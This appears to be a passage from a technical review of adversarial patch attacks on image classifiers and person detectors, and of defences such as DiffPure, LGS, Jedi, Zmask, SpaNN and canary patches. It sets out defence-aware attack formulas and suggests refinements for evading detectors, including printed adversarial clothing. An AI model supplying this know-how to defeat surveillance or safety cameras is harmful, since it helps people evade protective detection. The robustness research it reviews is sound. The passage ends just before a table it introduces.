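
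The strongest attack in *DiffBreak* changes groups of neighbouring pixels together. Isolated changes to single pixels tend to disappear in DiffPure's noise, while smooth changes survive. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% even with a majority vote over 128 runs. Kassis and colleagues replaced the limit of 8/255 per pixel with a limit on the change measured by a perceptual metric, which gave this attack more freedom than the others. The drop from 39.45% therefore reflects both a better method and a looser constraint.

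*TARO* (2026) repeated this attack and found a robust accuracy of 0.0% for two standard purification methods. It reported 90.10% for its own new defence and 85.41% for another recent one, but MimicDiffusion also once scored above 90%. The new high scores come from the designers' own test, which averaged 20 draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128.

The computation required still limits these tests. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, whose images are much larger.

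### Random transformations of the input

BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) applies a random selection of about 30 image transformations, including blurring, noise and JPEG compression, in random order. Its designers attacked it with a form of BPDA, training a small network to imitate each transformation and using that network's gradients. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and compared several sources of gradients on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the attacks averaged over random draws of the transformations.

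| Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.32 |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.49 |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.24 |

The defence was equally random in every row, so the drop from 52.32 to 25.24 comes from differences in gradient quality. The imitation networks did worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel depends only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, so the networks cannot imitate a crop that moves content across a 224-pixel image.

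Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence they could from differentiable transformations, automatically tuning each one's strength and frequency. On Imagenette, the defended model's accuracy was 89.04% without an attack and 70.79% under the usual EOT attack. A new attack with a different loss and a better optimiser reduced accuracy to 6.34%. They attribute the new attack's greater effectiveness to gradients that vary less between random draws.

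On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 33.83% under the usual attack and 29.91% under the new one, so the usual attack was nearly as strong. An evaluator who ran only the usual attack would have concluded that the defence protects Imagenette far better than CIFAR-10, but under the new attack it protects CIFAR-10 better.

Some randomised defences are so predictable that attackers don't need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging between 10 and 1,000 draws per step. With a single draw per step, and with the step size and number of steps adjusted, they still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads images, they needed 200 gradient computations instead of the original 30,000. The noise averaged out over successive steps,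 as it can in a long attack on DIFFender.

EOT helped when the defence added stronger noise. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, Gao and colleagues compared two attacks that each used 1,000 gradient computations per image. The attack with 100 steps and ten noise draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while the one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%. After breaking a series of defences in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence unless the design has a principled reason for it.

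### Training a model to ignore the randomness

Random transformations also make mistakes more likely on clean images. Designers usually compensate by training the classifier on transformed images until it gives the same label whichever transformation is drawn, a property Gao and colleagues call invariance. If the classifier were perfectly invariant, the transformation would never change a label, so it would no longer cause mistakes on clean images, but it wouldn't protect against attacks either.

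They illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number. Inputs average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier chooses the class by the input's sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, and retraining moves the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can move the input by 0.5 and a defence whose random number has a standard deviation of 1.

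| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct before and after attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the last column to measure robustness. The random shift raises it from 82.2% to 85.7%, but retraining reduces the gain and voting removes it. Even the initial gain is of doubtful value, because the defended classifier gives fewer correct answers under attack than the undefended one. Its score rises only because it also gave fewer correct answers before the attack.

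Real classifiers behaved similarly. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images and fine-tuned the classifier on them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, forcing a particular wrong label was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

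This trade-off need not apply to every patch defence. Gao and colleagues suggest that designers look for randomness that affects only attacked inputs. A filter that finds nothing in a clean image leaves it unchanged on every run, so the detector has no randomness to learn to ignore. DIFFender meets this condition only if its masks stay empty on clean images, and its loss of AP on clean images in the 2025 benchmark suggests that they sometimes don't.

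### Canary and woodpecker patches

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a randomised defence for object detectors that adds its own patches. A canary patch shows an ordinary object, such as a zebra, which the detector recognises in a clean image but misses when an adversarial patch is nearby.

1. The detector processes the image as usual.
2. The defence collects boxes whose scores are too low to count as detections but still above a small threshold. For YOLOv8, these scores lie between 0.05 and 0.25. A hidden person often leaves such a weak box, because the adversarial patch lowers the score without erasing it.
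3. The defence pastes a canary in or beside each weak box and runs the detector again.
4. If the detector misses any canary, the defence reports an attack. If there were no weak boxes to begin with, it treats the image as clean.

To make canaries fragile, Feng and colleagues optimised their pixels with the loss

$$L_{\text{canary}} = 2\,L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{patched}}$$

where each term on the right is the detector's error on the canary, first in clean images and then in images with an adversarial patch. The factor of 2 makes a miss in a clean image more costly and so limits false alarms.

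By contrast, Feng and colleagues optimised the woodpecker patch to make the hidden person detectable again, so the defence reports an attack if the detector finds an additional person after the woodpecker is added. Grey, black and random-noise squares in the same place did not have this effect in their example, so the woodpecker does not work merely by covering the adversarial patch.

Canaries had an F1 score of 0.948 and woodpeckers 0.885 against patches made without knowledge of the defence. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Using canaries and woodpeckers together raised the score to 0.964. Canaries raised a false alarm on 4.9% of clean images and woodpeckers on 1.4%. The checks took about 0.1 seconds per image.

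The defence can vary the object on the canary, its position and the number of canaries. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker has the code, the training data and every defensive patch prepared in advance. The attacker therefore knows all the combinations but not which one the system will use for the next image.

### The defence-aware attack on canaries and woodpeckers

Feng and colleagues attacked their own defence on YOLOv8, optimising a separate adversarial patch for each of 488 images. Against canaries, they used a loss that favoured patches that hid the person but left the canary detectable. Against the random versions, they summed the losses for every possible combination.

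| Defence | Possible combinations | Images on which the attack succeeded | Total attack time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe canary, always on the left | 1 | 338 | 381 hours |
| Giraffe, elephant or zebra canary, left or right | 6 | 0 | 906 hours |
| Woodpecker, always on the left | 1 | 228 | 333 hours |
| Woodpecker, left or right | 2 | 0 | 434 hours |

A fixed defensive patch therefore gave little protection against an attacker who knew about it, while choosing randomly among a few options appeared to stop the attack completely. Another 200 attack patches, made with a method that produces natural-looking images, also failed against the randomised versions.

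With two or six combinations, the attacker can add up all the losses exactly, as Feng and colleagues did, so gradient noise cannot explain this result. The protection must come either from the difficulty of making one patch that works against every combination, or from the attack failing to find such a patch even though one exists.

The zeros probably also depend on how Feng and colleagues counted successes. An attacker could reuse the 228 patches that beat the left-hand woodpecker. If each image has one weak box and the random version uses the same woodpecker on the left, it will choose the left side half the time, so about 114 of these patches should succeed on a single run. The same reasoning gives about 56 successes for the 338 patches that beat the giraffe on the left. A count of zero makes sense if a patch had to beat every combination, which is how Feng and colleagues describe a complete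 evasion, but a single attempt could still succeed.

Even by that standard, the drop from 228 to 0 is surprising. A patch beat the left-hand woodpecker on 47% of images. If the right-hand one were equally easy to beat and the two outcomes were independent, a patch would beat both on about 22% of images, or 106. Either the two requirements conflict strongly or the optimisation was too weak. The attack on two woodpeckers took only 1.3 times as long as the attack on one, and the attack on six canary combinations only 2.4 times as long. Unless the hardware processed the combinations in parallel, the attacks on the random versions took fewer steps. A stronger test would start from a patch that already beats one combination and add the others gradually.

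An attacker could also avoid the defensive patches by pushing the person's score below 0.05, so that no weak box remains. Feng and colleagues tried this on 40 images, enlarging the adversarial patch by 10% each time the optimisation failed. The patch's average area rose from 11,275 to 53,913 pixels, slightly more than the area of the person. This obstacle doesn't depend on randomness, so it would protect a fixed canary just as well.

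### Noisy gradients and unpredictable outcomes

Randomness can make a patch harder to optimise, and it can make the finished patch fail on some runs. More computing time overcomes the first difficulty but not necessarily the second. *Stochastic Security* (2020) expresses the average output of a randomised classifier as

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[f(T(x))\big]$$

where T is the random transformation and f the classifier. F itself is not random, so an attacker with enough draws can optimise against it like any other function. If the deployed system also averages over many draws, the attacker can predict its answer. If it uses a single draw, the best available patch may still fail on some of them.

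The attacks on DiffPure and BaRT gained most of their strength from better gradients, so much of the robustness first reported for these defences came from the difficulty of optimising against them. The canary defence with six combinations has almost no gradient noise, so its randomness can protect only by being unpredictable at run time.

How much this unpredictability helps depends on how often the attack has to succeed. Suppose a camera system makes an independent random draw for each of ten successive frames. The table compares patches that succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.2 per frame.

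| What the attacker needs | Success rate 0.8 per frame | Success rate 0.2 per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Success in all ten frames | 0.11 | Less than 0.000001 |
| Success in at least six frames | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Success in at least one frame | More than 0.999999 | 0.89 |

Someone hiding from a camera that raises an alarm at the first detection must evade it in every frame. Over ten frames, even the better patch succeeds with a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. An attacker who wants a car to brake for a pedestrian who isn't there may need only one false detection, in which case the weaker patch succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. Kassis and colleagues make the same point about spam and phishing filters, where an attacker can submit the same content again until it gets through.

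These figures assume that each frame's outcome is independent. But lighting and the person's distance from the camera can affect whether the patch works, so neighbouring frames will tend to have the same outcome. A system that draws one canary each morning and keeps it all day gets no benefit from repeated frames, because a patch that beats that canary can beat it in all ten frames.

If the defence draws a new canary combination for each frame, a patch that beats five of the six combinations would pass ten frames without an alarm with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or 0.16. Checking more frames also increases false alarms. At the canary's rate of 4.9% per clean image, ten independent frames would produce at least one false alarm about 39% of the time. An operator could require alarms in two or three frames before acting, but the attacker could then fail in one or two frames without triggering a response.

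## Finding the patch by a property it must have: LGS, Zmask and Jedi

LGS, Zmask and Jedi each look for one hand-chosen trait of patches, and use neither randomness nor a large pretrained model. Zheng and colleagues regard the traits that Zmask and Jedi look for as universal to patches, but not the one that LGS looks for. The original tests of all three date from 2018 to 2023, so they show how well the defences worked against the attacks of that period.

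### LGS and sharp changes between pixels

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, designed LGS to protect image classifiers. It measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 across the image:

$$g(x) = \frac{\lVert\nabla x\rVert - \min\lVert\nabla x\rVert}{\max\lVert\nabla x\rVert - \min\lVert\nabla x\rVert}$$

LGS then divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block whose average is not above 0.1. Finally it darkens what remains:

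$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x))$$

The factor λ sets how strongly LGS darkens pixels, and LGS caps λg at 1. In a flagged block with λ at 2.3, a pixel with a g of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with a g above about 0.43 turns black.

On ImageNet photographs, patches covering about 4% of the image lowered a classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 0.78%, and LGS raised it to 69.37%. On clean images, LGS lowered accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points.

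Naseer and colleagues also attacked LGS with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), using patches covering 2% of the image. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 88% of 1,000 images. The success rate fell to 73.3% with JPEG compression and 18% with LGS. They concluded that LGS was by far the most resistant of the defences they compared, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated this conclusion in their 2025 survey.

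The attack used the identity function as its substitute. This suits filters that change an image only slightly, but LGS can turn a patch almost black. Suppose a patch pixel has a brightness of 200 and a g of 0.3. LGS darkens it to 62. If the attacker smooths the neighbourhood until g is 0.1 and the block still counts as suspicious, LGS darkens the pixel only to 154. The identity function doesn't capture this gain, so the attack doesn't optimise for a smoother patch.

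The attacker can supply the missing information with an extra loss term:

$$L(\delta) = L_{\text{det}}(\delta) + \mu\,TV(\delta)$$

Zheng and colleagues bypassed LGS with this kind of smoothness term. A more precise attack would penalise only the part of each block's average that exceeds 0.1, or differentiate the formula for T directly, because only the block threshold and the cap lack useful derivatives.

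The attacker can also exploit the rescaling, because g depends on the sharpest edge in the whole image. Suppose that edge has a gradient of 100 and the patch averages 15, so the patch scores 0.15 and LGS darkens it. If the attacker adds a dot with a gradient of 200, the patch's score falls to about 0.075 and LGS no longer darkens it. This works only if the image has no very sharp edges already.

### Why smoothing a patch does not lower its entropy

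Jedi measures Shannon entropy, which depends on how often each pixel value occurs:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Here p(v) is the share of pixels with value v. Reordering the pixels leaves entropy unchanged but can change total variation, which for a single row is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels.

| Pixel row | Total variation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
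| 0, 255, 0, 255 | 765 | 1 |
| 0, 85, 170, 255 | 255 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 255, 255 | 255 | 1 |
| 128, 128, 128, 128 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who smooths the first row into the second cuts total variation by two thirds and evades a test that flags steps above 100. But the smoothing also doubles the entropy, because the row now has four values instead of two.

To pass LGS, a patch needs gentler slopes than this. If the sharpest edge in the picture is 255, the LGS threshold of 0.1 corresponds to an average step of 25.5. A ramp from 0 to 255 over 12 pixels has steps of about 23 and would pass, but its 12 different values give it an entropy of 3.6 bits.

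The third row has low total variation and low entropy because it consists of flat areas in few colours. A patch built this way might evade both LGS and Jedi, if it still fooled the detector.

### Jedi and high entropy

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) compared known patches with random crops of ordinary photographs and found that the patches' mean entropy was at least 30% higher, although the two distributions overlapped slightly. Jedi uses this difference to locate patches.

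1. It slides a window across the image and calculates the entropy inside it at each position.
2. It keeps the windows above a threshold and discards scattered ones, which usually come from the edges of ordinary objects.
3. A small autoencoder trained on typical patch shapes completes the remaining areas into a full mask.
4. Jedi repaints the masked area from its border inwards, using nearby pixels.

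The threshold depends on the image:

$$\text{thr} = \mu_{\text{clean}} + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}$$

Jedi sets its entropy threshold using two weights and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of window entropy in clean images. The first weight is fixed, and the second changes with the entropy of the image being checked. For example, if clean windows average 4 bits with a standard deviation of 1 and the weights sum to 1.5, Jedi flags windows above 5.5 bits.

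Tarchoun and colleagues tested person detectors with the patch that Thys and colleagues introduced. On CASIA, a set of indoor recordings, the patch lowered AP from 91.47 to 39.60 and Jedi restored it to 88.21. On the outdoor INRIA photographs, AP fell from 53.22 to 12.17 and Jedi raised it only to 28.03.

For their adaptive attack, they judged that entropy has no usable derivative, so they limited it instead of adding it to the loss:

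$$\min_\delta\; L_{\text{adv}}(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

The attack checks the patch's entropy at regular intervals. If the entropy is above the limit, the attack picks several colours at random and tests replacing each one with the most similar colour already in the patch. It keeps the replacement that leaves the attack most successful, and repeats this until the entropy is within the limit.

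The low-entropy patches partly evaded Jedi, but the entropy limit reduced their success rate on an image classifier from 64% to 8%. Tarchoun and colleagues did not run this attack on a person detector in the main paper, although the benchmark's claim about Jedi concerns detectors.

The limit was also stricter than Jedi requires. It applied to the whole patch, whereas Jedi measures one window at a time. A patch with four areas, each using its own two brightness levels equally often, has an entropy of 3 bits overall but only 1 bit in a window that lies inside one area. An attacker could instead penalise only the windows that exceed the threshold τ:

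$$L(\delta) = L_{\text{det}}(\delta) + \mu\sum_w \max\big(0,\,\tilde H_w(\delta)-\tau\big)$$

H̃ is a smooth version of entropy, computed with soft-edged bins like those suggested above for PAD.

### Zmask and strong activations

Zmask looks inside the network it protects. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel in selected layers on clean images. For a new image, Zmask converts each activation h into a z-score:

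$$z = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If a channel averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 5 has a z-score of 6. Single extreme values also occur in clean images, so Zmask averages the scores over large windows and then over smaller ones, which leaves mainly connected areas. Deeper layers separate patches from harmless content better than early layers do, but early layers locate them more precisely, so Zmask uses the deeper layers to choose a region and the early layers to outline the patch within it. It applies the mask only if an overall activation score d exceeds a threshold λ₀.

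On Faster R-CNN, adversarial patches of 200 by 200 pixels lowered mAP from 35.7 to 16.4, and Zmask raised it to 30.0. With a random patch of the same size, the undefended detector scored 30.8, so Zmask removed nearly all of the adversarial effect.

Rossolini and colleagues made Zmask differentiable up to the final mask threshold so that attackers could optimise through it. One of their two adaptive attacks tries to corrupt the mask:

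$$L(\delta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}(\delta) - (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BCE}}(\tilde M,\bar M)$$

Here M̃ is Zmask's soft mask, M̄ is the true patch area, and L_BCE is the error between them. This attack can succeed by leaving the patch visible or by making Zmask cover other parts of the image. The other attack replaces the mask error with a term that pushes d below λ₀, so that Zmask applies no mask.

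They ran both attacks with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and plotted the results for DDRNet, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Its score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes. Large ordinary patches lowered this score from 77.8 to 53.2 without a defence and to 69.1 with Zmask. Neither adaptive attack lowered it further than ordinary patches had. Patches that escaped detection completely did no appreciable damage. Rossolini and colleagues left LGS out of this comparison because Chiang, Chan and Wu had already described its weakness against defence-aware attacks in 2021.

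Both added terms keep rewarding the attacker after evasion has succeeded, which makes the loss inconsistent, like the one used against NutNet. In the attack on d, the reward rises from 0.69 when d equals λ₀ to 2.13 when d is 2 below it, although Zmask already applies no mask once d is just below λ₀. Penalising only the positive part of d − λ₀ would avoid this.

Feature norm clipping, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on the same observation that patches cause large activations, but it limits them instead of masking the patch. At each position in a layer, the activations of all channels form a vector v. The defence shortens v if its length exceeds a limit c. With a limit of 5, the vector (6, 8), whose length is 10, becomes (3, 4). An attacker can optimise through this operation directly or add

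$$\mu\sum_i \max(0,\,\lVert v_i\rVert - c)$$

to the loss, so that the patch works with activations that the defence leaves unchanged.

### Jujutsu and influence on the classifier

*Jujutsu* (2021) looks for a patch by its influence on a classifier's decision. It computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, and treats a dominant region as suspicious. A patch that forces a particular wrong label has to affect the output more than the real object does, so it should stand out on this map.

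The paper considers two adaptive attackers. The first trains a patch to fool the classifier and avoid detection at the same time. In general form, this attacker adds the saliency inside the patch to the loss:

$$L(\delta) = L_{\text{target}}(\delta) + \mu\,\text{Sal}(\delta)$$

The second strategy allows the patch to be detected but trains it to work even after the defence has masked 50% or 75% of it. Neither of the attacks on Zmask and Jedi described above used this strategy, although it could exploit incomplete masks.

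The argument for *Jujutsu* is weaker when the attack hides a person from a detector, because the patch only has to lower the confidence of the boxes around the person, not make the model prefer another label. Jujutsu also locates patches less accurately than Jedi. In the classifier tests by Tarchoun and colleagues, Jujutsu's masks overlapped the patch with an IoU above 0.5 in 11% of cases on ImageNet and 19% on Pascal VOC, compared with 87% and 91% for Jedi.

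### What the argument from universal properties requires

Let S(δ) be the strength of a patch and P(δ) the amount of the property it has. The strongest patch available to an attacker who keeps the property at or below p has strength

$$S^*(p) = \max_{\delta:\,P(\delta)\le p} S(\delta)$$

Every patch that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so tightening the limit can never raise S*, whatever the property is. A fall in S* therefore doesn't show on its own that the property is universal. The defence works only if S* is too low to be useful to an attacker at the threshold the defence applies.

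An experiment gives only a lower bound on S*. Tarchoun and colleagues reached a success rate of 8% under their entropy limit, which shows that the best possible patch succeeds at least that often.

### Is high entropy necessary or only typical?

Tarchoun and colleagues optimised a patch starting from a uniform image and found that its entropy rose until it was close to that of random noise. They suggest that an attacker has to pack a lot of information into a small area, but acknowledge that this still needs theoretical proof.

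The rise could simply be a by-product of optimisation, which changes each pixel by a slightly different amount. Without a penalty on entropy, nothing keeps the number of distinct pixel values low, and many of the differences between pixels may contribute little to the attack.

An evaluator could check this by rounding the brightness values of a finished greyscale patch to 32 evenly spaced levels. No pixel would change by more than about 4 out of 255, but entropy would fall to at most 5 bits. Patches trained to withstand noise and brightness changes should still work after such small changes. If this patch did, the collapse to 8% would come largely from the colour-replacement search.

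Rounding would help much less with a printed patch, because the camera adds noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, even a flat area has an entropy of about 3 bits. Four equally common, well-separated levels then give about 5 bits, and 32 levels give nearly 8. To keep entropy low, a printed patch would need large areas of very few colours, which is a much tighter restriction than rounding the colours of a digital patch.

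Results on natural-looking patches are mixed. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi handles them about as well as ordinary patches, and conclude that even these may need high entropy. But in their localisation table, Jedi found 38.80% of the natural-looking patches on INRIA, while LGS found 73.11%.

The AdvCloak patch was not designed to evade LGS, Jedi or Zmask, but it still hid people from detectors that used them. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it lowered AP to 30.56 with LGS, 35.24 with Jedi and 42.07 with Zmask, compared with 64.14 with NutNet. AdvCloak may lack the properties that the three defences measure, or they may have detected it and masked the wrong area.

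The benchmark's one appearing patch also raises doubts about entropy. On YOLOv2, the AP for false people, where lower is better, was 35.43 without a defence, 3.13 with LGS, 6.50 with Zmask and 19.26 with Jedi. LGS did best even though the property it relies on is supposedly not universal, but one patch is a small sample.

The link between activations and attack strength is better supported than the link with entropy, because Rossolini and colleagues generated patches with different weights on the two goals and found that weaker activations went with weaker attacks. They say they cannot explain why some layers react more strongly than others, so a patch might work mainly through layers that Zmask does not monitor.

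### How much room does the threshold leave?

Even if effective patches need some amount of a property, they may need less than the defence's detection threshold. Tarchoun and colleagues tested patches limited to 7 and 5 bits of entropy and, in a separate experiment, fixed Jedi thresholds between 5.00 and 6.12 bits. A patch limited to 5.5 or 6 bits might therefore be more effective than one limited to 5 bits and still evade some versions of Jedi, but they did not test these limits.

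Jedi's threshold also changes with the image, which may make attacks easier in busy scenes. Image windows that cover foliage or crowds have high entropy even without a patch, so a threshold low enough to catch every patch would also mask much of the background. The weak recovery on the outdoor INRIA photographs fits this explanation. An attacker who can choose where to stand could pick a background that makes the patch stand out less.

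In LGS, the strength setting λ controls a similar trade-off between accuracy on patched and clean images. Against patches covering 4% of the image, Naseer and colleagues measured 69.37% accuracy with λ at 2.3 and 55.67% with λ at 1.5. The lower setting was 1.7 points more accurate on clean images.

### Can a larger patch compensate?

These defences measure properties per pixel or per window, so an attacker may be able to spread the same effect over a larger area. Even if a patch must carry a certain amount of information, a larger patch can carry it at lower entropy. A 50 by 50 pixel patch with an entropy of 8 bits per pixel can carry up to 20,000 bits. At 5 bits per pixel it can carry only 12,500, but a 64 by 64 pixel patch can carry 20,480. If information were all that mattered, increasing the area by about 64% would make up for the lower entropy.

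Activations may add up in the same way. If a later layer sums its inputs, 300 positions with a z-score of 2 could have as much influence as 100 positions with a z-score of 6. Zmask averages over windows, so it would score the larger patch lower at each position.

Naseer and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that larger patches weaken LGS. Any claim that a patch must have a certain property therefore has to specify the patch size. Attackers have since defeated Jedi, LGS and feature norm clipping with larger patches and adversarial clothing.

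### SpaNN and the use of many thresholds

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue that a single threshold makes a defence brittle, because an attacker can adapt the patch to that value. SpaNN instead examines the activations of the network's first convolutional layer at 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the strongest activation.

At each threshold, SpaNN marks the positions that are at least that active and groups adjacent ones into clusters. It records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network converts the resulting 80 numbers into a score for the whole image. SpaNN raises an alarm but does not remove the patch. *Saliuitl* (2025), a related defence, aims to restore the correct output and reports that it is robust to an attacker who has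 full knowledge of the defence.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on INRIA with a natural-looking patch that was not in its training data. SpaNN correctly classified 90.2% of clean and successfully attacked images, compared with 68.9% for a version of Jedi that only raises an alarm.

For the adaptive attack, they combined the usual hiding loss with SpaNN's score:

$$L_a(\delta) = (1-\gamma)\,L(\delta) + \gamma\,L_{\text{SpaNN}}(\delta)$$

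Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and trained five patches for each. As γ increased, the patches evaded SpaNN more often, but their success against the undefended detector fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. They conclude that SpaNN is robust to this attacker.

SpaNN uses 20 thresholds but still produces one score and compares it with one value, so an attacker only has to lower that score. The marking and clustering steps lack useful derivatives, and the paper's section on adaptive attacks does not explain how the attack handled them. Repeating the attack on versions with one, four and 20 thresholds would show whether the extra thresholds make evasion harder. They make little difference against non-adaptive attacks. On INRIA, accuracy against the patch of Thys and colleagues was 95.0% with four thresholds and 97.6% with 20.

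The patches trained against SpaNN also lowered Jedi's detection rate more than the adaptive tests in Jedi's own paper did, even though the attack did not target Jedi or limit entropy. This seems to contradict the claim that attackers cannot evade Jedi, although many of these patches no longer hid anyone.

The alarm version of Jedi reports an attack only if masking the suspicious area changes the detector's output. If a patch has no effect, masking it may change nothing, so Jedi raises no alarm even if it has found the patch. Before any adaptation, this version classified only 50.9% of images correctly when the attacks were ineffective, which is close to guessing. Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted effective and ineffective attacks together when they measured the drop after adaptation, so part of it may come from weak patches. Jedi's detection rate on the patches that still hid people would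 show how many of those patches evaded it.

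## Adversarial clothes that defeated nine defences

An attacker might get past feature norm clipping, LGS and Jedi by spreading the attack over a larger area. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first with larger patches and then with a printed shirt and trousers. With each of nine defences in place, the clothes hid their wearers from a detector in most of the filmed frames.

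### Norm clipping against larger patches

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed norm clipping, which limits large activations wherever they occur and so does not rely on an assumed patch size.

Zhang and colleagues set the edge of the patch in proportion to the diagonal d of the person's box:

$$l = 0.2\,\kappa\,d$$

The relative size κ ranged from 1 to 1.5. For a box of 80 by 183 pixels, which has a diagonal of about 200 pixels, the patch's edge therefore grows from 40 to 60 pixels and its area from 11% to 25% of the box.

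The attacks targeted Faster R-CNN on the INRIA photographs. At the baseline patch size, the detector with norm clipping kept an AP above 53 against every patch, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. As the patches grew, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60 against patches made for the undefended detector but fell quickly against patches optimised through norm clipping. At 1.5 times the baseline edge length, these adaptive patches removed the benefit of the defence.

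The drop can't be due to larger patches hiding more of the person, because the non-adaptive patches hid just as much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger patch gives the attacker more room to optimise. They stored every patch at 300 by 300 pixels to keep the number of adjustable values constant, but more of the attacker's detail still reaches the detector when the patch is larger. In the example above, the small patch takes up about 1,600 pixels of the detector's input and the large one 3,600. The experiment covers only one defence, one detector and one attack method.

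### From a patch to a shirt and trousers

Clothes are a more practical way to cover a large area than a big board, and they work from more directions. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on simulated people seen from changing viewpoints. Its camouflage clothing had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 86.2% across several detectors, while in one comparison the patch of Thys and colleagues reached 12.6%.

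Zhang and colleagues designed their clothes with a simulation from *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023). One optimisation step runs as follows.

1. The software dresses a three-dimensional model of a person in a shirt and trousers. A flat image, the texture map, holds the colour of every point on the fabric.
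2. It bends the model slightly to imitate moving cloth, chooses a random camera angle and lighting, and pastes the resulting picture onto a background photograph.
3. The detector processes the picture, and the attacker reads off the confidence of the "person" box that overlaps the true person most.
4. Backpropagation carries the derivative of this confidence through the detector and the rendering software to the texture map, whose colours then change to lower it.

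Imitating the cloth's movement during optimisation makes the attack much more effective. When Hu and colleagues printed their own designs, the version optimised this way had an ASR of 85.94%, compared with 19.27% for the version optimised without the movement. They restricted the pattern to natural-looking camouflage. Zhang and colleagues dropped this restriction and optimised every pixel of the texture map, adding a smoothness penalty to help the pattern survive printing.

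They also added position jittering, because fabric never sits on a body exactly as it does on the model. The attacker optimises a map 10% larger than needed in each direction and uses a randomly placed crop at each step. For a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel map, the larger map is 1,100 by 1,100, and the crop can start 0 to 100 pixels along each side. The printed clothes use the central crop. In simulation, textures optimised with jittering lost less of their effect when the pattern shifted.

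### One texture against three detectors

An attacker who doesn't know which defence a camera uses needs clothes that work against several. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had already described how to optimise a T-shirt against more than one detector. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to three versions of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one with norm clipping, and one with adversarial training, which teaches the detector on attacked images. With equal weights, such an ensemble loss is

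$$L(\delta) = L_{\text{undefended}}(\delta) + L_{\text{clipped}}(\delta) + L_{\text{trained}}(\delta)$$

The table shows each version's AP in simulation.

| Texture optimised on | Undefended | Norm clipping | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 0.03 | 7.59 | 62.65 |
| Norm clipping | 1.94 | 0.91 | 69.12 |
| Adversarial training | 4.40 | 22.30 | 5.97 |
| All three | 0.19 | 3.71 | 11.08 |

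Textures made for the first two versions hardly affected the adversarially trained detector. The ensemble texture was slightly weaker against each version than the texture made for that version, but it still reduced every version's AP to 11.08 or less.

### Results in simulation and on film

Zhang and colleagues printed the four textures on fabric and had them sewn into shirts and trousers. They filmed two people turning in circles about 4 metres from the camera and took frames at regular intervals. An attack succeeded if the detector produced no person detection with both a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. Every reported rate is a multiple of 1/128, so each result probably comes from 128 frames.

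Three of the nine defences are new here. IDBD looks for windows with high entropy and sharp pixel changes, APE finds unusual activations inside the detector and limits them, and UDF adds a specially trained frame to the image. The table gives results for textures optimised on the undefended detector and on the ensemble. Higher AP and lower ASR are better for the defender.

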